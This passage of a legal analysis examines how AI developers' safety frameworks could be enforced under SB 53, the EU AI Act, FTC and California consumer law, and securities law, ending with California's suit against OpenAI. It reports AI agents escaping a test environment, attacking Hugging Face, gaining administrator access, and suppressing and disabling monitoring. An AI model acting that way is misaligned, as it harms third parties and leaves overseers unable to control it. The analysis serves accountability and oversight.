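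Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, raised a similar question. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations applied, then that it had done additional ones. Outsiders can see the difference in scores, but they would need Google's records to tell whether it ran the promised evaluations in time.

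### Can a later clarification cure a breach?

OpenAI published its explanation in the system card on the day it released the model and did not change the framework. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

If OpenAI was only explaining its existing rule, a court could use the explanation to help interpret the 2025 text, but would still have to decide whether the text supported it. If OpenAI was adding a new condition, that condition could apply only from the date of the change and could not excuse earlier conduct. If the change was material, SB 53 would also have required OpenAI to publish it within 30 days, by 7 March if it took effect on the day of the release.

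A quick correction could still reduce the penalty by making the breach less severe, and it could stop the breach from continuing if the new version actually applied. But if a company could erase a breach by reinterpreting the clause afterwards, the duty to follow its own framework would have little effect.

### The good-faith exception

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements that were also reasonable, so an honest but careless claim would not qualify.

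The exception could help OpenAI if the state alleged that its safety claims were misleading. The introduction's statement that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards" might have led readers to think it was using every safeguard for a High-risk model. OpenAI could point out that it explained its narrower interpretation, and the weakness of its monitoring, later in the same document. This disclosure makes deliberate deception harder to prove, but a court would still have to decide whether the introduction was reasonable.

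The exception would not excuse the missing safeguards, because legislators added it only to the ban on misleading statements. If OpenAI honestly misread the clause, it could avoid liability for saying it complied but still owe a penalty for not complying. Its honesty would matter mainly in judging how severe the violation was.

### The different question in the EU

The meaning of "in conjunction with" would matter much less in the EU, because the European Commission would have to prove a breach of the AI Act itself. The main question would be whether OpenAI had dealt with the danger of a misaligned model well enough to satisfy Article 55.

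This stops a developer from escaping its legal duties by wording its framework carefully. It also makes the case more technical, because the Commission must show that the company's precautions were inadequate, not just that they differed from what it promised. A developer that broke an unusually strict framework might still have complied with the Act. GPT-5.3-Codex was also released almost six months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

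In its current framework, OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if its regular review finds that it has not followed the EU's Code of Practice. Such a plan could help the Commission by showing what OpenAI thought had gone wrong, but the Commission would still have to establish that the failure broke the law.

### Writing the clause so that someone can check it

A clear numerical threshold is not enough to make a promise enforceable, because the developer can still dispute which models it covers. Gallagher describes an August 2025 framework in which xAI ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

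OpenAI's misalignment clause could be rewritten in either of the following ways. Both versions are hypothetical.

| Version | Wording | Evidence that would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | "Before more than 100 employees can use a model that we classify or treat as High in cybersecurity, the Safety Advisory Group will sign a report showing that our monitoring blocked at least 95 per cent of harmful actions in a specified test. This applies whatever the model's purpose or autonomy." | The model's rating, dated access logs, the signed report and the test results |
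| Not checkable | "We will apply appropriate safeguards against misalignment to highly capable models that we use internally at significant scale." | Expert evidence on what was appropriate, other developers' practices and internal warnings |

Under the checkable version, an investigator could compare the date the 101st employee gained access with the date on the report, then check or repeat the test. The state would not have to prove that the model was autonomous or dangerous. A developer could still avoid the rule by limiting access to 100 people, and a poor test could make weak monitoring look effective.

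Under the other version, the state would have a strong case if the company had used no safeguards, or if its own safety staff had called them inadequate and managers had gone ahead anyway. Without such evidence, each side could produce a credible expert, and the state would probably fail to prove a breach.

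## Treating a broken promise as deception

OpenAI might persuade a court that its Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy outside SB 53. But the company published the document, and customers, journalists and legislators could read it as an account of how OpenAI handles dangerous models. If that account was untrue, consumer-protection law offers another way to hold the company responsible.

An authority that takes this route acts against the deception rather than enforcing the policy itself. It has to prove that the company misled people about its conduct and that the truth would have mattered to them. The false claim can appear in a blog post, an advertisement or an interview, and it can be about subjects outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, such as election interference.

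### The elements of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer-protection agency in the United States. It enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which makes unfair or deceptive commercial practices unlawful but does not define deception. The FTC (1983) set out its definition in a policy statement addressed to the chair of a congressional committee. Deception has three elements:

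- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers;
- an interpretation that is reasonable for consumers in the circumstances;
- materiality, meaning that the claim or omission is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was misled. It considers the overall impression a statement gives, so accurate details further down a page may not make up for a false headline. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

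That last rule could change the outcome of a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards is ambiguous, which might help the company in a penalty case under SB 53. But under the FTC's test, the ambiguity would count against OpenAI if reasonable readers took the clause to promise safeguards that the company had not installed. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For a technical safety policy, that group might be software developers and corporate customers, who would read the table more closely than the general public would.

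Materiality is harder to predict. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if it significantly involves health or safety. A developer could answer that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality, and that a safety claim normally concerns danger to the buyer, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI model could hurt people who had never used it. A customer who switched to a more careful developer would be no safer from the first developer's models.

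Polling gives the FTC only limited help in showing that a safety promise mattered to customers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cited an Associated Press-NORC survey in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. That shows public concern, but not that anyone would cancel a subscription over a missing safeguard. The FTC accepts more direct evidence, such as a reliable consumer survey or a higher price for the product with the advertised feature. Corporate customers may provide the best evidence, especially if they asked about a developer's safety policy before signing a contract.

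### How voluntary privacy policies became enforceable

The FTC first used this approach against a website's privacy promises in the late 1990s, when no general federal law required websites to have a privacy policy. The case was against GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages for more than two million members. The FTC alleged that the company told new members it would not release "optional" details, such as their income and occupation, without permission, and then disclosed those details to outside marketers.

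The agency did not need a privacy statute, because it could compare what GeoCities had told its members with what the company did. The case ended in a consent order, the FTC's *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1999), which banned the company from misrepresenting why it collected personal information. The order also required the company to post a prominent privacy notice and obtain parents' consent before collecting information from young children. The law firm Wiggin's *Beware* (2000) warned other companies that websites could be liable even without specific privacy legislation.

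GeoCities did not admit breaking the law. But once the order was final, each violation could cost it up to $11,000, so its statements about privacy now carried a specific legal risk. Facebook settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it had violated the resulting order.

A voluntary policy could lead to an enforceable order against an AI developer in the same way. The FTC might recover little or no money in the first case, but the settlement could forbid the developer to misrepresent its safety tests and require it to keep records of them. If the developer misled the public again, the FTC would only have to prove that it had breached the order.

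The comparison has two weaknesses. GeoCities and Facebook settled, so no court ruled in those cases on how far a voluntary policy binds a company. The companies also made their privacy promises directly to people who gave them personal information in return. A developer's promise to test for biological weapons is made to the public at large, so it is harder to say who was deceived.

### Changing the promise

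A developer may reply that it reserved the right to revise its policy, but such a clause did not protect Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme.

Gateway wrote in its 2001 privacy policy, "We do not sell, rent or loan any personally identifiable information," except with explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting out customers' names, addresses, telephone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On 20 June it posted a new policy that allowed the practice, but it did not tell customers about the change and continued to rent out information collected under the old policy.

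The FTC made three charges in its complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004). First, it alleged that Gateway's original promise was false because the company had rented out customers' data without consent. Second, it alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, because doing so was likely to cause substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Third, it alleged that Gateway had broken its promise to notify customers of material changes. That promise was part of the clause on revisions, which might otherwise have served as a defence.

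The settlement let Gateway change its policy for information it collected in the future. To apply a changed policy to older information, Gateway needed each customer's express consent, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004). Gateway also gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The order was to last 20 years.

Against AI developers, the first and third charges are more useful than the second. A developer that abandons a safeguard in March but doesn't remove it from its policy until June has misdescribed its conduct for three months. A developer that promises to announce changes and then quietly edits the page has broken that promise. Neither argument would apply to a company that announces a change before acting on it. Anthropic published its February 2026 revision with its reasons, so Gateway would provide little basis for a case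 over the withdrawn pledge alone.

The charge about old data is harder to apply to AI safety policies. Gateway's customers could not take back information they had already supplied, but a customer who dislikes a new safety policy can usually stop using the model. The argument might work if a company had paid for a year's service, or built a product on a model, because of a safeguard that the developer then removed. Even then, the FTC would have to identify a substantial injury to the company.

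### California and the Nike case

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. The state can prove that a practice is "fraudulent" by showing that "members of the public are likely to be deceived", without proving fraud in the ordinary sense. Even a literally true statement can meet this test.

The best precedent on a company's statements about its own conduct is the California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002). From 1996, journalists and campaigners accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of underpaying workers, exposing them to toxic chemicals and allowing physical and sexual abuse. Nike replied that the workers were protected from abuse and that the factories complied with local wage and safety laws. It made these claims in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors.

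Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike under the state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law. Two lower courts dismissed the case because they considered Nike's statements part of a public debate, which the constitutional guarantee of free speech strongly protects. The California Supreme Court reversed 4–3, classifying the statements as commercial speech, which receives less protection and which a state can ban if it is false or misleading.

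The court considered who was speaking, whom the message was meant to reach and what it was about. Nike sold shoes, so it was a commercial speaker. It wanted to influence buyers, including the athletic departments that purchased its products. It also made factual claims about its own operations, which it was in a good position to check. The public debate over Nike's factories did not entitle the company to make false claims about them.

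An AI developer's account of its safety testing fits this legal test fairly well. The developer sells access to its models, knows which tests it has run, and often publishes the results on the day it releases a product. The intended audience can include reporters and reviewers who are likely to influence customers, so a developer could not avoid the test merely by giving the information to a journalist. It would have a better argument that the test excludes testimony to legislators or a prediction about the future of AI, because neither is mainly a factual claim to customers about its business.

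The California court decided only that the case could continue, not that Nike had lied. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without resolving the free-speech question. California courts still use the precedent. Go Syfert's citation entry, *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, lists decisions from 2025 that relied on it.

Kasky could sue without having bought anything, but California voters changed that rule in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The Attorney General does not have to show such a loss and, unlike private plaintiffs, can seek civil penalties. Few customers could show a financial loss from a broken safety policy, so the state is much more likely to sue over one. Its November suit against OpenAI includes claims under this law.

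### Codes of conduct in the EU

EU consumer law has a rule written specifically for broken voluntary commitments. It is Article 6(2)(b) of the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A company misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code of conduct that it has undertaken to follow, provided that:

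- the commitment is firm and someone can verify it, so an aspiration is not enough;
- the company has indicated in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that the code binds it;
- the breach is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision that they would not otherwise have taken.

The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that no law imposes. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI could qualify, because companies choose whether to sign it. The Commission cannot fine a company merely for departing from the Code. But if a signatory advertised its chatbot as complying with the Code and then skipped an evaluation that the Code clearly required, a national consumer authority could argue that the advertisement was misleading.

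It is less clear whether one company's own safety policy is a "code". The directive allows a single trader to be responsible for writing a code, which supports counting such a policy as one. But it also describes a code as defining the behaviour of "traders who undertake to be bound", which sounds like rules that several companies share. An authority could avoid the dispute by using Article 6(1), which prohibits misleading consumers about the extent of a company's commitments, the risks of a product or the results of tests on it, whether or not the claims appear in a code.

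Under the directive, an authority does not have to prove that the company acted intentionally or negligently, or that a consumer lost anything. Courts and authorities can also require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. A developer that advertised a safety test could then have to show that it ran the test, which would spare the authority much of the difficulty of obtaining internal records.

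But the directive covers only commercial practices directed at consumers. It excludes communications aimed at investors and sales to other businesses, which account for much of the demand for advanced AI models. If another EU rule governs a specific aspect of a commercial practice, that rule takes priority, so a developer could argue that the AI Act already determines what developers must disclose about systemic risk. National authorities and courts enforce the directive, so the AI Office would not bring the case.

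Falsely claiming to have signed a code is easier to punish. The European Union lists it among practices that are always unfair, so the authority does not have to show any effect on consumers' decisions. For example, Meta could not advertise itself as a signatory of the Code of Practice. A company that signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, would take a risk by claiming to have signed the whole Code.

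### The main defences

Developers accused of deception will usually argue that their words were too vague to be false, that they sincerely meant a promise when they made it, or that nobody relied on it. The strength of each defence depends on which law applies.

| Law | Whose understanding counts | Must the authority prove intent? | Must anyone have relied on the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Reasonable consumers | No | No |
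| California's UCL, "fraudulent" branch | Members of the public | No | Not if the Attorney General sues |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The average consumer | No | No, but the practice must be likely to affect a purchasing decision |
| US securities fraud | Reasonable investors | Usually intent or recklessness | Not if the SEC sues; yes if investors sue |

A developer's strongest defence in all of them is that its promise was vague. American lawyers call exaggerated praise that nobody takes seriously "puffery", and the FTC generally does not pursue it. A claim to be "deeply committed to safety" is probably puffery. However, the FTC rejected a puffery defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

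An opinion can also be deceptive if the speaker does not believe it or if it implies false facts. An authority would struggle to prove that OpenAI's "holistic judgment" of a model's danger was wrong, but it could have a good case if internal records showed that the company's own experts had concluded the opposite.

The sincerity defence comes from ordinary fraud law, under which a broken promise is fraudulent only if the speaker never meant to keep it. Consumer law is stricter. The FTC treats failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, and in its Gateway complaint it did not allege that the company had planned to rent out data when it wrote its policy. But Gateway had written "we do not", which customers would read as a description of current practice. A developer that writes "we intend to" or "we expect to" has more freedom to change its plans.

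Almost nobody reads a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot, but the FTC and California's Attorney General can prove deception without producing a customer who did. They would still need to show that the promise was important enough to influence people. That should be easier if the developer repeated it in advertising, since companies rarely pay to advertise things they think customers do not care about.

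### Where courts draw the line in securities cases

Courts have examined corporate statements about safety most closely in lawsuits accusing companies of misleading investors. Securities fraud is usually harder to prove, because it generally requires showing intent or recklessness. But judges have had to separate vague reassurance from factual claims in much the same way.

BP promised to improve safety after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. In April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and investors sued over what the company had told them between the two accidents. A federal court in Texas dismissed claims based on general assurances but allowed some more specific ones to proceed. Among other things, the investors alleged that BP had promoted its new safety management system without making clear that it did not cover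 rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon.

In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld a decision not to let those investors who had bought shares before the spill bring a class action on their theory of damages. Some of them might have bought the shares even knowing the true risk, and the court saw no way to settle that for everyone at once. A private suit over an AI safety policy could run into the same problem, which is another reason to expect public authorities to bring most of these cases.

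A number was much easier to challenge than a description of safety. In the days after the blowout, BP told investors that the well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day, although it had far higher internal estimates. In 2012 it agreed to pay $525 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over the figure.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds is closer to a dispute over an AI developer's policy. SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks, and in 2020 hackers used its updates to break into customers' systems, including those of government agencies. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in October 2023, relying partly on a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described its password rules and controls on who could access its systems.

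In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He regarded the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts about its commitment to security as puffery. He let the fraud claims over the Security Statement continue because the SEC had alleged that employees knew the controls were much weaker than the company claimed. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could also read it on a public website.

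In November 2025, before any trial, the SEC dropped the claims that had survived the judge's early review, so the case ended without a penalty or a ruling on whether SolarWinds had deceived anyone. Engelmayer's distinction is still useful for AI. A developer's statement that it takes security seriously is probably safe, but a web page describing who can access its model weights could support a fraud claim if staff knew the description was false.

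Securities law is becoming more relevant to AI developers. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that Anthropic expected its shares to begin trading in November 2026, while OpenAI had ruled out going public that year. Public companies have some legal protection for forward-looking statements that they accompany with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded statements made in an initial public offering. Investors might also care more about a safety policy than chatbot users do, because an accident or a paused release could lower the value of their shares.

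### Three statements from OpenAI's policies

OpenAI's current documents contain examples of an aspiration, a statement of present practice and a conditional promise.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states an aspiration when it says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That would still be true if OpenAI consulted nobody about a particular model. It could be misleading if OpenAI had already decided never to consult outsiders, because readers would reasonably take "may" to mean that consultation was a real possibility, but an authority would have no case without a document recording that decision. Anthropic's "roadmap" goals are similarly hard to enforce, but the grades it has promised to give itself would be factual claims, so it would take a legal risk if it gave itself a pass for work it had not done.

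The statement of present practice is in the same OpenAI document, where the company writes that this framework and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices". The sentence could matter because it presents the older, supposedly voluntary document as an account of what OpenAI does. If OpenAI was ignoring an important safeguard in the Preparedness Framework when it published the sentence, an authority could call the sentence false without proving that the safeguard was legally binding.

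OpenAI would answer that "describe" is a general word and that the Preparedness Framework leaves its managers a lot of discretion. It could also argue that the document was for regulators and did not influence consumers. That last argument seems stronger when the consumer is an ordinary chatbot user than when it is a corporate customer that examined the company's safety documents before buying. If the case concerned catastrophic risk, California could also use SB 53's own ban on misleading statements. OpenAI could plead reasonable good faith under that ban, but not under the FTC Act or the "fraudulent" branch of the UCL.

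OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a conditional promise that systems that reach the "High" level of capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment. Until a model reaches that level, the promise concerns the future, and OpenAI could say that it sincerely meant to comply. Once OpenAI treats a model as High and releases it, a reasonable reader who knows the policy will conclude that the safeguards are in place. The promise is then a claim about an existing product, and OpenAI's earlier sincerity matters much less.

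"Sufficiently" is still open to argument. An authority would have a good case if OpenAI had installed no relevant safeguard, or if its staff had recorded that the safeguards were inadequate, but a weak one if experts merely disagreed about how much protection was enough. OpenAI's disclosures in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card would help its defence with respect to people who had read the card, but perhaps not customers who had seen only the policy and the announcement.

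### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A senior official told ABC News that the agency was examining alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

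On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. They ran to about 50 pages for each company and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what happened during the summer's incidents. That comparison would suit a deception case, but the documents could equally support an unfairness claim, for which the FTC would have to show substantial injury instead of a false statement.

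An unfairness claim may fit some of the incidents better than a deception claim. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an unfairness claim would not require Hugging Face to have believed anything OpenAI published about safety. The FTC could try to show that the attack caused consumers an injury they could not reasonably avoid. A deception case would need a statement to customers, such as a claim that the company tested its agents in a secure environment.

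The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company filed publicly to sell its shares. An agency spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) also reported, citing Reuters, that the inquiry covered METR, the research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had told Reuters in September that companies should be held responsible for harm caused by their chatbots. He said reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If the evidence supports him, a developer will find it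 harder to blame a false safety claim on a model's unpredictable behaviour.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the states allege violations of consumer-protection laws. Infobae reported that, as of 4 November 2026, the FTC itself had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the executives' testimony.

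## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued before the FTC had decided whether to act. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a case in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without permission. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business; the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it; and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add other parties later.

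In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI later admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this figure is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that the figure counts cases OpenAI itself reported as losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some of these cases may have been trivial.

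The state makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and one for public nuisance. No court has ruled on either, so what follows is one side's account.

### The allegations

The state's first allegation is that OpenAI misled people about its testing. OpenAI had repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure research environments. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. The state also relies on OpenAI's claim that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That claim is hard to reconcile with constant oversight.

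Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He does not name those policies in the complaint's introduction. They could be published documents, such as the Preparedness Framework, or unpublished internal security rules. The difference matters because a company cannot deceive the public by breaking a rule it never disclosed.

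A third allegation is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The state stresses that OpenAI builds protections into its public models but removes them from experimental ones. Removing them is less troubling than it sounds, because a developer needs a version that will not refuse to hack in order to measure how well a model can do it, and the public is better off if somebody measures this. The better question is whether the test environment was secure enough for a model without those protections. NPR reported that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, which weakens its position on that question.

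The state also alleges that agents got into code repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases, and that a swarm of them gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, singled out a June intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal. If OpenAI knew about that intrusion before the July tests, it would struggle to call the Hugging Face attack a surprise. If it found out only afterwards, the intrusion is evidence of weak monitoring but not of an ignored warning.

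Finally, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He also accuses it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates an investigative subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates one to October. Both may be right, because the state refers to more than one subpoena.

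OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times, according to Myrow. The two accounts are compatible because a company chooses what to explain in a briefing, and the state was asking for records.

### What the state wants from the court

The state wants injunctions, an order to abate (remove) the nuisance, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. IBTimes UK put the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations.

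NPR reported that the state also asked for monetary damages, but neither the complaint's title nor IBTimes UK's more detailed account of the relief sought mentions them. If the title lists all the relief sought, this case would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses, and the company would have to sue separately to recover them.

The claim for profits may be hard to prove because OpenAI did not sell the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The state would have to connect unsafe testing to revenue from products, perhaps by showing that it let OpenAI release models sooner or spend less on security. Nobody outside the company could currently estimate how much OpenAI gained.

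Court orders to change OpenAI's conduct probably matter more to the state than money. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) described the suit as an effort to force the company to change its business practices. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add safeguards, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The state could gain that account even if it lost at trial, but Myrow cautioned that an early settlement could prevent it.

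A drastic order could also hurt California financially. The Los Angeles Times cited a report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This might influence an Attorney General negotiating a settlement, though a judge would not have to consider it.

### Where is SB 53?

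The caption of California's first big AI safety case cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities abate nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, the state's new AI safety law. Associated Press, NPR and IBTimes UK describe the same two claims, and none of them mentions SB 53.

Bonta could still argue within the UCL claim that OpenAI broke SB 53, even without citing SB 53 in the caption, because the UCL's "unlawful" branch lets the state base its claim on a breach of almost any other law. The allegation about discouraging employees would suit this approach, since SB 53 bars developers from silencing their safety staff. As of early December 2026, public accounts of the case do not show whether he has made this argument.

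Nor do those accounts explain why he did not sue directly under SB 53. The likely reasons are matters of inference:

- The reporting duty was a poor fit. A state emergency official had told legislators in August that the attack did not meet the threshold, and OpenAI would have quoted him.
- OpenAI's designated framework is vague. To use the firmer promises in the Preparedness Framework, the state would first have had to prove that SB 53 covers that document.
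- SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk. The UCL lets the state complain about hacked websites without connecting them to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- SB 53's enforcement clause provides for penalties, whereas Bonta mainly wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models.

Timing is not a good explanation. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

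California may also add a claim under SB 53 later. The state says it does not yet know the full extent of OpenAI's violations. If discovery produced a record of a skipped test or a false statement about catastrophic risk, Bonta could ask to add one. Suing under older laws first gets him access to the evidence without having to win an argument about which of OpenAI's documents is binding.

### Proving unfair competition

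The state can win under the UCL by proving just one kind of practice, whether unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The "fraudulent" branch looks most promising because Bonta does not have to prove that a customer relied on OpenAI's statements or lost money.

OpenAI's assurances about testing resemble the factory claims in the Nike case, and the state can compare them with the company's later admissions. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reported.

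"Strict control" and "constant oversight" are the state's descriptions of what OpenAI promised, so OpenAI's exact words will matter a great deal. If OpenAI wrote that it monitored every test in real time, and it did not, the state has a strong case. If it wrote only that it used monitoring to reduce risk, one missed escape would not make the statement false. A claim from 2024 might have been accurate for that year's models and tests, so the state will want statements that OpenAI made, or left in place, during the risky tests.

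A puffery defence might cover the word "robust", but it would work less well for a description of a sealed test environment, particularly if staff knew the seal was poor.

For the "unlawful" branch, the state must show that OpenAI broke another law. IBTimes UK's summary of the claim includes letting agents access other organisations' systems without authorisation, which suggests computer-crime laws. Those laws are hard to apply to an attack that nobody at OpenAI ordered, because the federal statute covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation and California's covers those who do it "knowingly". The state would have to persuade the court that OpenAI had the necessary knowledge because it ran dangerous agents and ignored signs that they were getting out. That argument is weak for the first escape but gets stronger if escapes continue.

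Under the "unfair" branch, the state does not have to prove a false statement or a breach of another law. Courts have used several tests for unfairness, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. The state can therefore argue that the testing itself was unfair, however OpenAI described it. The judge also has very little guidance on how much containment is enough, because there is no accepted standard for testing models of this kind.

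### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

Public nuisance claims were first used against things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. In California, the state must show that the defendant created or helped to create a substantial and unreasonable interference with health, property or another right that the public shares. The interference must affect a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's summary, Bonta argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and anyone who uses the internet.

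California courts have been more open than many others to nuisance claims against companies over their products. The leading example is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which ten cities and counties sued over lead paint in old houses. A state appeal court upheld the liability of three companies because they, or businesses they had acquired, had actively promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Making and selling the paint would not have been enough. The court limited the clean-up to houses built before 1951 because the evidence of promotion did not extend to later years. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

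Opioid nuisance suits in California had mixed results. In 2021, an Orange County judge rejected a claim by three counties and the city of Oakland against several drug manufacturers. He found that even if some of the marketing was misleading, the local governments had not proved that it caused doctors to write medically inappropriate prescriptions. In 2022, a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable under California nuisance law because its pharmacies had filled large numbers of suspicious prescriptions without properly checking them.

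The case against OpenAI is closer to the one against Walgreens than to those against the drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' drugs did harm after doctors prescribed them and patients took them, but OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face and could have stopped the test. The usual objection to these claims, that a company no longer controls a product once it has sold it, therefore does not apply.

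Knowledge is also easier to establish than it might seem, because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to the state. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". But a general warning about the technology does not show that OpenAI knew a particular test environment was defective. The companies in the ConAgra case lost because they knew about the specific danger of the use they promoted. The state will want documents showing that OpenAI's staff had identified the actual weakness, or an earlier escape, before July.

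The hardest part of the nuisance claim to prove is harm to the public. Lead paint and opioids had injured large numbers of people before anyone sued. The known harm here is to a company, some websites and databases, and at least one government portal. Most of the harms Bonta fears, including attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, have not happened. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance before it causes damage, but they generally want evidence that the damage is likely, not just conceivable. Without that requirement, almost any risky research could count as a nuisance.

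The 80 incidents therefore matter mainly as evidence of what may happen next. If many of them involved agents reaching outside systems, the state can argue that another serious attack will eventually happen, but if most were agents exceeding their permissions inside a closed environment, OpenAI can cite them as proof that containment usually works. The company told Myrow that it had not identified another incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The court cannot choose between these readings without the details that Bonta complains are missing.

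OpenAI will probably add that it has already fixed the problem. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company has promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and much more spending on intervening when agents misbehave. Voluntary repairs would weaken the case for an injunction, but the state could respond by citing OpenAI's later disclosures. The October report about disabled monitoring came after those promises, and in November the company published research that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

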